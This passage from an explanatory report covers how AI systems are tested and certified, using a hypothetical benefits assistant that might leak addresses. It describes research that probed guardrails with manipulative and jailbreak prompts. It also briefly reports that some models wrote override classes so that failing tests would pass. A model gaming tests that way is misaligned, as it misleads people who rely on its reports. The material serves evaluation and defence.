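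Their most important experiment tested whether inputs that cause errors raise coverage more than harmless changes do. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of altered copies. In one set, small changes made the model answer wrongly. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne", for example, reversed its verdict on whether two questions meant the same thing. In the other set, similar changes, such as "How" to "Htow", left the verdict unchanged. Adding either set to the originals usually raised coverage, but the error-causing texts raised it by only 0.32 percentage points more on average than the harmless ones.

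Most of the differences for measures other than NLC and NLC+ were statistically reliable, so neuron coverage does respond to errors, but too slightly to be useful. If the contractor added new prompts and coverage rose, the most likely explanation would be that the prompts were unusual, whether or not the assistant had leaked anything.

Neuron coverage was much better at measuring variety. The researchers measured coverage for a suite of varied texts and two suites made by slightly altering a small number of texts. Coverage ranked the three in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations (a configuration is a model combined with a measure and its settings) on the classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarising. In a similar test, a suite with texts from two categories scored higher than suites with texts from only one, as expected, in 30 of 33 configurations.

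Coverage also helped somewhat in the search for errors. A program made 10,000 altered versions of 1,000 starting texts. When it chose the changes at random, 1,589 versions caused a classification error. When it kept building on texts that raised any of three coverage measures, the number rose to 2,045, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The simplest measure, used alone, added only 15 errors. The search using all three measures took about 265 seconds longer, and a random search given that extra time might have narrowed the difference.

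Ren and colleagues found similar results across the model sizes they tried, but they did not test prompts designed to trick an assistant into breaking its instructions. For the benefits office, neuron coverage might show that many of the 10,000 questions are near-copies, though it does not estimate how often the assistant reveals an address.

### Covering what the system is supposed to do

Coverage can also count requirements instead of parts of the program. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) applies this to code that a language model writes from a description. One example asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. A faulty version leaves out the −1 rule. A test with $n = 1$ and $m = 5$ runs every statement in this version and passes. A second test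 with $n = 7$ and $m = 5$ reveals the fault but runs no new statements, so it looks redundant under statement coverage. A list of requirements would show that the first test left the −1 rule untested.

Tambon and colleagues use a language model to decide which requirements a test covers. A program first splits the description into separate requirements. They then give the model the description and one test, and ask whether the test follows from the description. They calculate the entropy score $H = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model answers "yes", so a lower score means "yes" is more likely.

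The next step uses a technique called spotlighting to make the model give more weight to one requirement. A language model combines information from different tokens, and its attention weights determine how much each token contributes. Spotlighting increases the weights on a chosen passage. If a requirement gets 5% of the attention and the target is 10%, spotlighting doubles its weights and then rescales all the weights to add up to one, which brings the requirement's share to about 9.5%.

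The requirement $R_i$ counts as covered by the test $T$ if

$$H(T \mid R_i \text{ spotlighted}) - H(T \mid \text{whole description}) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold of zero or slightly below, which the researchers set using a few training examples. If extra attention to "return −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$" raised the probability of a "yes" from 80% to 90%, for example, $H$ would fall from 0.22 to 0.11. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. The researchers acknowledge that attention may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so a covered requirement is in effect a judge's opinion, and the judge may be wrong.

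GPT-4.1-nano then added tests to suites that had missed a known fault. In one condition it received the faulty code with the uncovered lines marked, and in the other the description with the uncovered requirements marked.

| Benchmark | Faults | Detected with code coverage | Detected with prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 16 (18.2%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 16 (23.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

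Prompt coverage did better by 31 and 34 percentage points, more than doubling the number of faults detected. Some of this advantage may come from what the model was given rather than from the coverage measure. Faulty code can lead a model to the wrong answer, as in the Saturday example, and only the first condition included that code. A third condition with the description but no marks would have shown how much the marks contributed. Code coverage also helped find nine faults that prompt coverage missed, so the two methods partly complement each other.

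### A coverage list for the benefits assistant

Tambon and colleagues tested their method only on short programming tasks, but the contractor could keep a simpler list by hand. Suppose it sorts its questions by the office's twelve topics and five kinds of caller (clients, relatives, carers, landlords and officials), which makes 60 combinations. If the contractor spreads its 10,000 tests evenly, each combination gets about 167, and the contractor can truthfully report that the suite covers all 60.

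The office then knows which kinds of case the contractor tried, but not how the assistant will behave in untested cases, even within a covered combination. All 167 of the tests about carers and personal details might ask "Where does she live?" in slightly different words and never include the request that gets the assistant to reveal the address. Treating the combination as safe would require a uniformity hypothesis, and the list provides no evidence for one.

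The list also depends on what its makers thought to include. If nobody had thought of carers, the list would have four kinds of caller and 48 combinations, and the contractor could report full coverage without testing the case that leaks. Leaving out carers would have the same effect as the missing check for zero payments.

Rules with the word "never" are particularly easy to mark as covered. One test in which a caller asks for an address and the assistant refuses is enough to cover "never reveal a client's home address", although the rule applies to every question anyone might ask. The office also cannot derive a limit on the failure rate from having covered all 60 combinations, because the list gives rare and common kinds of call equal weight.

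The list is most useful where the counts are low. If it shows no tests in which a landlord asks about a client's change of address, the contractor can write some before launch.

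## How language models change the testing of software

The benefits assistant depends on ordinary software, including the program that looks up a client's file and the filter that blocks answers containing a stored address. That software needs tests too, and many developers now ask a language model to write them. A model can produce a thousand tests quickly, but it is harder to decide which to keep and whether their expected answers are right.

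### Keeping the tests that run, pass and add something

Most test generators work in a loop. A program sends the model some code, usually with its existing tests, and asks for more tests. It then runs whatever the model returns and throws away the tests that fall short. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe an early industrial version called TestGen-LLM, which applied three filters in order:

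1. The test must build, meaning that it compiles together with the app's existing code.
2. It must pass five times out of five. This removes tests that expect the wrong answer, as well as "flaky" tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although nothing has changed.
3. It must raise coverage by running code that no existing test runs.

On two Instagram products, 75% of the generated tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% raised coverage, so the filters rejected three in four. At later events, Meta's engineers reviewed the tests that passed the filters and accepted 73% of them. The filters don't depend on trust in the model, because the program checks each test by running it.

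The second filter discards every new test that fails. Such a test may have found a bug or may expect the wrong answer, and TestGen-LLM has no automatic way to determine which. Alshahwan and colleagues chose to discard them all because they thought a wrong answer more likely. The remaining tests are useful as regression tests, but they don't reveal bugs already in the code.

Tests from newer models still need the filters. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that only about half the tests from a simple prompting method passed. When a test failed to compile or run, the models sometimes wrote extra classes to override parts of the program instead of correcting the test. Such a test might pass because it checks the replacement code rather than the real program.

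### Tests aimed at a particular worry

TestGen-LLM's third filter favours any test that reaches new code, whatever the code does. An office worried about addresses would rather have tests about addresses. Meta's later system, ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener), starts from a worry of this kind. As Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, it uses a language model to write both the mutants and the tests. At the benefits office, it would work like this:

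1. An engineer describes the worry in ordinary words or supplies an earlier bug of the same kind, such as "the system gave a client's address to someone who wasn't a caseworker".
2. The model rewrites part of the program to contain a similar bug. It might delete the line that checks whether the person asking is a caseworker.
3. The system runs the existing tests on this mutant. If one of them fails, the office can already catch the fault, so the system drops the mutant.
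4. The model tries to weed out mutants that behave exactly like the original.
5. The model writes a new test, and the system keeps it only if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

Between October and December 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code that group related functions) from platforms including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. The model wrote 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 compiled and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of those as behaving differently from the original code, and the system produced 571 tests from them. Almost half of the tests, 277, ran no new lines of code, so TestGen-LLM's coverage filter would have discarded them.

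Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They also rated 175 for relevance to privacy and judged 36% of those possibly or definitely relevant. Many of the accepted tests were therefore useful for other reasons, such as covering an awkward special case. The two teams had different standards. Messenger's engineers accepted 90% of the tests and WhatsApp's accepted 56%, although WhatsApp's engineers found slightly more of them relevant. For an office that wanted tests about addresses, the 36% relevance rate would be more informative than the acceptance rate.

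On its engineering blog, Meta describes the tests as "guaranteed to catch those mutants". This is accurate, because the system has already run each test on its mutant and recorded the failure. But the guarantee covers only that mutant, so a test that catches the missing caseworker check might not catch a fault that prints the address on a letter to somebody else. ACH also failed to produce a test for most of its mutants. Foster and colleagues estimate that it caught about 15% of those that were not harmless rewrites.

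The procedure also treats the original program as correct, since every test has to pass on it. If the original already gives addresses to the wrong people, ACH can keep a test that requires that behaviour.

### When a bug becomes the expected answer

The test-oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing what the right output should be. Suppose the office's lookup function should give addresses only to caseworkers, but a programmer has mistakenly included registered carers. Nothing in the code marks this as a mistake, so a model working from the code may well write a test that expects a carer's request for an address to return "14 Mill Lane". The test builds, passes five times and perhaps raises coverage. When someone later corrects the mistake by removing the carers' access, the test fails, which makes the correction look like a new fault.

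*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used 318 methods (functions belonging to a class) from real Java projects, each in a buggy and a corrected version. Eleven models wrote tests from one version or the other, and the researchers ran every test on both. If a test passes only on the buggy version, its expected result matches the faulty behaviour, while a test that passes only on the corrected version exposes the bug.

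| What the model worked from | Tests that defend the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A model's description of the buggy code's purpose | 2.69% | 4.50% |

The other tests did not distinguish the two versions. In one example, a method should have treated "abc" as equal to the same three letters stored in a different type of text object. The buggy version returned false, and a model wrote a test that expected false.

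For the last row of the table, a model first described what the method was meant to do, using clues such as its name, and then wrote tests from this description without seeing the code. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers left the buggy code in the prompt beside the description. Models that reason step by step before answering defended bugs more often than the others (4.61% against 2.94%), which gives little reason to expect that better code-reading alone will solve the problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

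When the same model writes both a program and its tests, the order in which it writes them affects how many faults the tests detect. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written independently of the code detected 25% of faults, while those written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

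Tests written by a language model can stay in a project for a long time. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted small faults into 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests required the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. A normal filter, which discards failing tests, would have removed the tests that revealed faults and kept those that required the faulty behaviour.

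Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-defending tests through later changes to each project, and 83% to 91% still defended their fault at the end. Almost all the others no longer did because developers had rewritten the faulty code. At some point, the developers' own tests caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but fewer than 8% in Qiskit and pandas. The study assumed that developers accept generated tests without checking them, so careful review should lower these figures.

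The office could reduce the risk by giving the model its written rule, "only caseworkers may see a client's address", without the code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested this on ten real bugs with five models. The models' expected answers agreed more closely with the written requirement than with the program. Ten bugs is a small sample, though, and withholding the code gave only a limited improvement in the larger experiment by Hamidi and colleagues.

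### More coverage without more faults found

A test that passes only when a bug is present still counts towards coverage. To find out how much this matters, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, examined 101,123 generated tests for the same 318 methods. Some coverage measures helped predict which model's tests would catch more real bugs when the models wrote them from correct code, but coverage was unreliable when the code already contained the bug. Unlike Inozemtseva and Holmes, they found little sign that suite size explained the relationship.

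Tests with high totals can also leave out some kinds of input. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, studied 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. Where a function could receive a missing value, the tests tried one in only 34.8% of cases. They tried negative numbers in 23.8% of cases and empty inputs in 38.8%, but true-or-false values in over 93%. They also rarely checked error-handling code. Such a suite could easily miss a case like the client with no payments, whose record made the averaging function divide by zero.

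### Rules checked on many generated inputs

A tester doesn't always need an expected answer for each input. In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that every correct output must satisfy, and a program checks it on many generated inputs. For a program $f$ and a rule $P$, the aim is to check that

$$\text{for every valid input } x,\quad P(x, f(x)) \text{ is true.}$$

There are usually too many valid inputs to try them all, so a generator draws a sample. Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, draws 100 by default. If one breaks the rule, the library looks for a smaller input that also breaks it, which makes the bug easier to understand.

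For the office's filter, the rule might be that no caller receives an answer containing the stored address, whatever the address is and whatever text surrounds it. Suppose the filter mishandles apostrophes and lets "2 St Mary's Court" through. A generator that uses every keyboard character would probably try an apostrophe soon. The library might then reduce the failing address to a single apostrophe, so the programmer could see which character the filter mishandles.

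A rule can still be too weak. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function and the rule that its output must be in order. A function that loses half the numbers would pass, because the remaining ones are in order.

Choosing good rules takes time and knowledge of the program, so models could be especially useful here. For *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, propose rules, test them and report any bugs. It produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs, but only 32% to be bugs they would report to the maintainers. The run cost about $5,500, or roughly $10 per valid bug by their estimate. The true cost per bug may be higher, because they drew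 the 50 reports from the 80% that the model had ranked highest. Among the very highest-ranked reports, 18 of 21 were valid.

One of these bugs was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. Rounding errors sometimes caused a function to return a negative number when it never should, and the maintainers accepted a correction. Another report concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The model's rule was that Easter falls on a Sunday, and the function broke it in some years under the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the two calendar systems differ. Even a rule that sounds obviously right may therefore need checking by someone who knows what the program is for.

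Naziri and colleagues tried the same method with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten harder targets, including databases and compilers. Maintainers confirmed 109 of the 180 reports they received, rejected three and had not yet responded to 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Much of this accuracy came from checking test failures before reporting them. A model discarded likely false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining candidate. In a separate sample of 30 raw test failures, only nine were real bugs.

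Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results rather than crashes or similar failures, so a tool that looked only for crashes would have missed them. The documentation stated the rule behind 78% of the tests. This gives those tests some protection against the carer problem, since a bug in the code won't necessarily appear in the documentation too.

### Who does the work now

Writing tests is now cheap enough to try on code that nobody had time to test before. Naziri and colleagues paid about $2.20 in model fees for each feature tested with Claude Opus 5. A cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, cost about four cents per feature, but its tests reached less of the code. Models have not replaced specialised tools. A program designed to find compiler crashes found 23, while the model-written tests found four different ones.

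More human effort now goes into deciding which failures matter. Meta has begun to generate "catching" tests, which fail on a proposed change but pass on the version before it. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) contrasts these with "hardening" tests like ACH's, which pass when they are added and guard against later changes. A catching test can find a bug before release, but it may also fail because the programmer meant to change the behaviour. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, sorted these cases with written rules and language models, which cut human review by about 70%. They then asked engineers about 41 suspicious failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in use. An engineer could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes.

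Evidence from other companies mostly concerns whether engineers accept the tests. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation* (2026) reports that engineers at one company adopted 2,730 of 3,196 generated test scripts (85.4%) in a deployment that began in March 2025. They had to rewrite expected answers by hand where the underlying data changed quickly. The adoption rate shows that engineers found the scripts usable, but it does not measure how many faults the scripts catch.

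In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the study looked at test-writing at the time of a bug fix and gave the model relevant material from the project, whereas people had written the existing tests for general purposes.

At the benefits office, someone who knows the rules would spend less time writing tests and more time stating who may see an address and checking what the generated tests expect. A reviewer who checks only whether tests pass would approve the test that wrongly expects the software to give a carer the address.

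Making tests easier to write does not change what passing them establishes. If the lookup function passes 10,000 model-written tests, the results cover only those 10,000 inputs. Property-based tests have the same limit, even though their rules are stated for every input. If the generator for the address filter used only letters, digits and spaces, it would never try an address with an apostrophe, such as "2 St Mary's Court".

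## What random sampling shows about failure rates

Suppose the contractor draws its 10,000 test questions at random from last year's calls instead of writing them by hand, and the assistant again passes every test. The office still doesn't know how the assistant would handle the other calls, but it can now work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

Call the failure rate $p$. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the assistant leaked an address in one call in 1,000, a clean run of 10,000 would happen about once in 22,000 attempts, so the office can dismiss that possibility. If it leaked in one call in 100,000, a clean run would have a probability of about 90%. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would give a clean run a 5% chance:

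$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The resulting $p$ is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

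A national service that used the assistant a million times a day could leak 300 addresses a day and still be within the limit from 10,000 clean tests. For an office with 200,000 calls a year, the same limit allows up to 60 leaks a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests, as many as the office's calls over 15 years.

Doctors call the approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no adverse events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports on an automatic evaluator that made no false admissions in 20 trials. It gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-positive rate rather than concluding that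 the rate is zero.

A random sample of 10,000 calls would very probably have caught the carer problem, which had a failure rate of one in 2,000. The chance of missing it would have been 0.7%, compared with 61% for a sample of 1,000 calls.

### When some tests fail

If the sample contains failures, the same reasoning gives a higher limit. With $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the Clopper-Pearson method finds the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

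$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

For $k=0$ this is the formula for a clean run. For 10,000 tests, it gives these limits:

| Failures seen | Measured rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.063% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.170% |

Clopper-Pearson works for yes-or-no results. Sometimes the result is a score instead, such as a judge's rating of how much personal information an answer reveals, from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality covers the average of any such scores. With 95% confidence,

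$$\text{true average} \le \text{measured average} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 tests, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.012 to the average score, whatever the scores were. If the tests are yes-or-no and there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 1.2%, about 40 times the Clopper-Pearson limit. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 1.5 trillion tests. Proofs often use Hoeffding's inequality because it is simple and assumes little about the scores, but it is a poor choice for rare failures.

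### What "95% confidence" means

If 100 offices each ran 10,000 tests on an assistant whose true failure rate was just above 0.03%, about five of them would see no failures and wrongly conclude that the rate was below 0.03%.

The 95% is not the probability that a particular office's assistant is within the limit, though people commonly read confidence intervals this way, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. That probability depends on both the test results and how common leaky assistants were to begin with. If most of the contractor's earlier products leaked more often than the limit, a clean run from its latest product is more likely to be luck than one from a contractor with a good record would be.

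Bayesian statistics does give a probability for the particular assistant, but that probability depends on an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the tests. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, 10,000 clean tests give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%, almost exactly the same number.

The upper limit is also not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be zero. The difference matters when someone has to guarantee that errors will stay below a limit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined rules for deciding when to act on a model's output under such a guarantee. The usual rule, which relied on the measured error rate, failed to meet its guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, with average violation rates of 29% to 48%. A stricter rule reduced those rates to 1.5–2.7% but allowed 51 to 165 fewer decisions per 1,000.

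### Error bars that shrink to zero

In 2024, error bars were still uncommon in reports of language-model tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to publish them, using the standard textbook formula. If a share $s$ of $n$ tests fail, the 95% interval is

$$s \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues checked how well the formula works on small tests by simulating models with known true scores. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

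The formula doesn't work when the test finds no failures. With $s=0$ the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the office were certain that the assistant never fails. Bowyer and colleagues present this as a problem with small tests, but for rare failures it is just as bad with 10,000 questions.

They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's approximate intervals, because Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. That is sensible advice for comparing models, but the extra width is worth having for a safety limit. After $n$ tests with no failures, Wilson's one-sided 95% limit is about $2.7/n$. An assistant with a failure rate just above that would still get through all $n$ tests without failing 6.7% of the time, which is more than the intended 5%.

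### Writing down the distribution of prompts

An office that has no call logs, or wants to test situations the logs rarely contain, can invent a distribution and sample from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for this. The user supplies a network of scenario pieces and links those that belong together. The program picks pieces at random with stated probabilities, turns them into a prompt, and repeats this independently. A test oracle checks each answer, and the system reports a Clopper-Pearson interval.

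The benefits office could write a program that picks a client, a topic, a kind of caller and a wording. Anyone could read the program and object, for example, that only one in 10,000 of its callers is a carer. The certificate would apply to the program's mixture of calls, which might differ from the mixture of real calls.

In one Lumos experiment, the model Qwen2-VL had to say whether a right turn was possible in simulated driving scenes. It always was, but the model answered correctly in 83% of clear-weather scenes and only 6% of scenes with heavy rain. With 200 scenes in each condition, the 95% intervals were 78–88% and 3–10%. A sample of 200 is plenty to detect a difference that large, but 200 tests without a failure would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 1.5%.

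In another experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues combined random sampling with BEAVER, the program that computes proven bounds for one prompt at a time. They took ten requests for a private email address from the Enron archive and prefixed each with random mixtures of manipulative instructions. BEAVER bounded the probability of a leak for 50 prompts per request, and the researchers used a relative of Hoeffding's inequality to turn these results into bounds on the average. For the small model Qwen3 4B, the bounds on the average leak probability were 24% and 48%. When they sampled one answer per prompt with the default settings, the interval was 1–6%. The intervals differ because BEAVER covers the whole range of answers the model could generate, whereas sampling covers the answers it gives at those settings. A certificate therefore has to state the decoding settings as well as the prompts.

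### Certifying a filter

A sampling limit can also help choose a system's settings. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this for a system in which a second model, the guardrail, checks an answer while the first model writes it. Whenever the guardrail flags a statement as unsafe, the system deletes it and generates another. A threshold controls how readily the system does this.

The method belongs to a family called conformal risk control. It uses a set of calibration prompts and assumes that they come from the same distribution as future prompts, without assuming anything about how the model works. The guardrail gives each answer a risk score between 0 and 1. If the average score over $N$ calibration prompts is $\hat R$, one upper limit on the true average is the value $r$ above $\hat R$ that solves

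$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{r}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-r}=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence. C-SafeGen calculates a second limit from the binomial distribution and uses the smaller of the two. If every calibration answer scores zero, the equation gives $r = 1-\delta^{1/N}$, which at 95% confidence is the $3/N$ rule again.

To choose a threshold, the system calculates an upper limit on the risk for each candidate and keeps those whose limit is below a target. Kang and colleagues tested the method with a target of 0.10 on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the models' safety training. The measured risk stayed below 0.10 at every threshold they evaluated.

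The proof limits only the average risk across prompts, although the theorem's wording seems to limit the risk for each one. Some prompts could therefore be much riskier than 0.10. The risk is also the guardrail's own score, so if the guardrail fails to recognise "number fourteen on Mill Lane" as an address, the leak adds almost nothing to the certified risk.

### Certifying a judge on its own training data

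An office might adapt a judge model to its own rules using a few hundred labelled examples. Testing the judge on those same examples would overstate its accuracy, because it was trained on them. The usual solution is to hold some examples back for testing, but that leaves fewer for training.

PAC-Bayes methods (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use all the examples for both purposes and add a penalty for complexity. The idea is that a judge that takes few bits to describe had few opportunities to fit the examples by luck. There are at most $2^b$ judges with a description of $b$ bits, so one can divide the 5% chance of error among all of them. Together with Hoeffding's inequality, this gives a simple version of the bound:

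$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a tighter version of the simple formula. They start from an existing safety judge, which doesn't count towards $b$ because it was fixed before they saw the examples, and store only the changes made in training. By severely restricting those changes, they could store them in as few as 80 bits for a model with eight billion weights. At 80 bits, the simple formula would add 19 percentage points with 792 examples and one point with 300,567.

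With 792 examples, the certified upper limits on the five judges' error rates were 36–40%, and the judges were wrong 14–20% of the time on separate test data. With 300,567 examples, the limits were 17–23% and the judges were wrong 16–21% of the time. A common training method called LoRA produced more accurate judges, but its changes took between 800,000 and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and the certified limit was 100%, which guarantees nothing.

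The certificate holds with 95% confidence if the examples are independent and come from the same source as the answers the judge will check. The model that writes those answers must stay fixed, along with its decoding settings, instructions and the distribution of prompts. Lamb and colleagues also found that the older method of holding back about 10% of the examples gave tighter limits than PAC-Bayes on their two smallest datasets. Even their best certificate allows a judge to be wrong about one answer in six, which is far too high an error rate for an office that needs to recognise leaks that may happen once in 10,000 calls.

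### Picking a winner and stopping early

Suppose the contractor builds 20 versions of the assistant, each with a failure rate of 0.03%, and tests each one on 10,000 random calls. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version shows none. If the contractor delivers that version and reports only its result, the office will wrongly conclude that its failure rate is below 0.03%.

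The remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error by 20 before calculating each limit. Even with 20 candidates to choose from, the limit for a clean run only doubles, from $3/n$ to about $6/n$, or 0.06%. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use this correction to choose the instructions for a judge that screens messages. They write 20 candidate instructions using one set of examples and calculate Clopper-Pearson limits using another. Among the candidates whose limit on missed violations is low enough, they choose the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages.

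In a task about disclosing sensitive information, the target was to miss at most 30% of violations. The chosen instructions missed 15% of those in fresh test data, while plain instructions missed 52%. In four of 12 other settings, none of the 20 candidates qualified. A second method, which kept rewriting the instructions in response to earlier results, found a qualifying version in all 12. To keep the statistics valid, it could use the protected examples only through a procedure that limited how much each result revealed. Similarly, if the contractor fixes the assistant until it passes the same 10,000 calls, those calls are no longer a random sample for the repaired version, and the office needs new ones.

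Checking results as they arrive causes a similar problem. Suppose the office wants to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the true rate is exactly one in 1,000. A plan that requires 2,995 tests without a failure has a 5% chance of wrongly approving the assistant. If a test fails, the contractor might continue to about 4,740 tests, where one failure is acceptable under the Clopper-Pearson method. Allowing this extension raises the probability of wrongly approving the assistant to 7.6%. If the contractor can keep extending the test until three failures are allowed, the probability reaches about 11%.

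One solution is to plan the checks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With ten checks, the limit after 10,000 clean tests is 0.053% instead of 0.03%. Another is a bound that is meant to hold after every test at once, so that the tester can stop at any time. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes one for repeated answers to a single prompt:

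$$\text{true rate} \le \text{measured rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

After each answer, the program compares the bounds with a permitted failure rate. It accepts the prompt if the upper bound is within the permitted rate and rejects it if the lower bound is above that rate. Otherwise it generates another answer, up to a maximum. In an experiment that permitted a 40% rate of invalid answers and at most 40 tries, the program accepted all the easy factual questions after an average of 9.3 answers. It rejected all the hard ones, such as questions about future events, after an average of 6.1.

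Those averages don't fit the formula. At 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 17 clean answers to accept a prompt at the 40% limit and at least seven invalid ones to reject it. Its bounds also appear slightly too narrow to hold for an unlimited number of answers. The idea of a bound that stays valid when sampling stops early is sound, but an office shouldn't rely on this version without checking it.

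Deciding when to stop as results come in does little to reduce the number of failure-free tests needed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) proves that, for a system that never fails, the best plan with a fixed number of tests is almost optimal. With a single stream of tests, any valid method that decides when to stop along the way reduces the average number of responses by less than one compared with that plan.

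### Related questions and changing models

All these limits assume that the tests are independent, and related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. After Miller allowed for this, the uncertainty in one model's score was 3.05 times as large as the formula for independent questions gave. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, the 9,622 questions provided only about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

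If the contractor's 10,000 tests were 100 random questions in 100 wordings each, and all wordings of a question passed or failed together, the office would have only 100 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3% instead of 0.03%. Miller's correction estimates how strongly related results vary together, but it is zero when every test passes because the results don't vary. The office can't tell from a clean run whether the results are related in this way, so it has to know how the contractor drew the questions.

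Asking the same question repeatedly gives a better estimate of how often the model fails on that question, but no information about other questions. Testing 10,000 different questions once each therefore gives a better limit on the overall failure rate than testing 100 questions 100 times each.

*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that a judge trained on data can also make the results depend on one another in ways that invalidate a certificate. The system may then appear to have passed a statistical test while still breaking its safety rule.

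The model also has to stay the same throughout testing. If the contractor spread its 10,000 tests evenly over five successive versions of the assistant, only 2,000 of them apply to the current version, and the upper limit on its leak rate is 0.15%. Including the other 8,000 tests would require an argument that the updates did not affect the leak rate.

### An average is not a promise to each caller

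A failure rate of 0.03% could mean that every call has the same small chance of revealing the address, or that the assistant always reveals it in response to certain questions, which make up three in every 10,000 calls, and never otherwise. In the second case, a client's former partner who knows one of those questions is certain to get the address.

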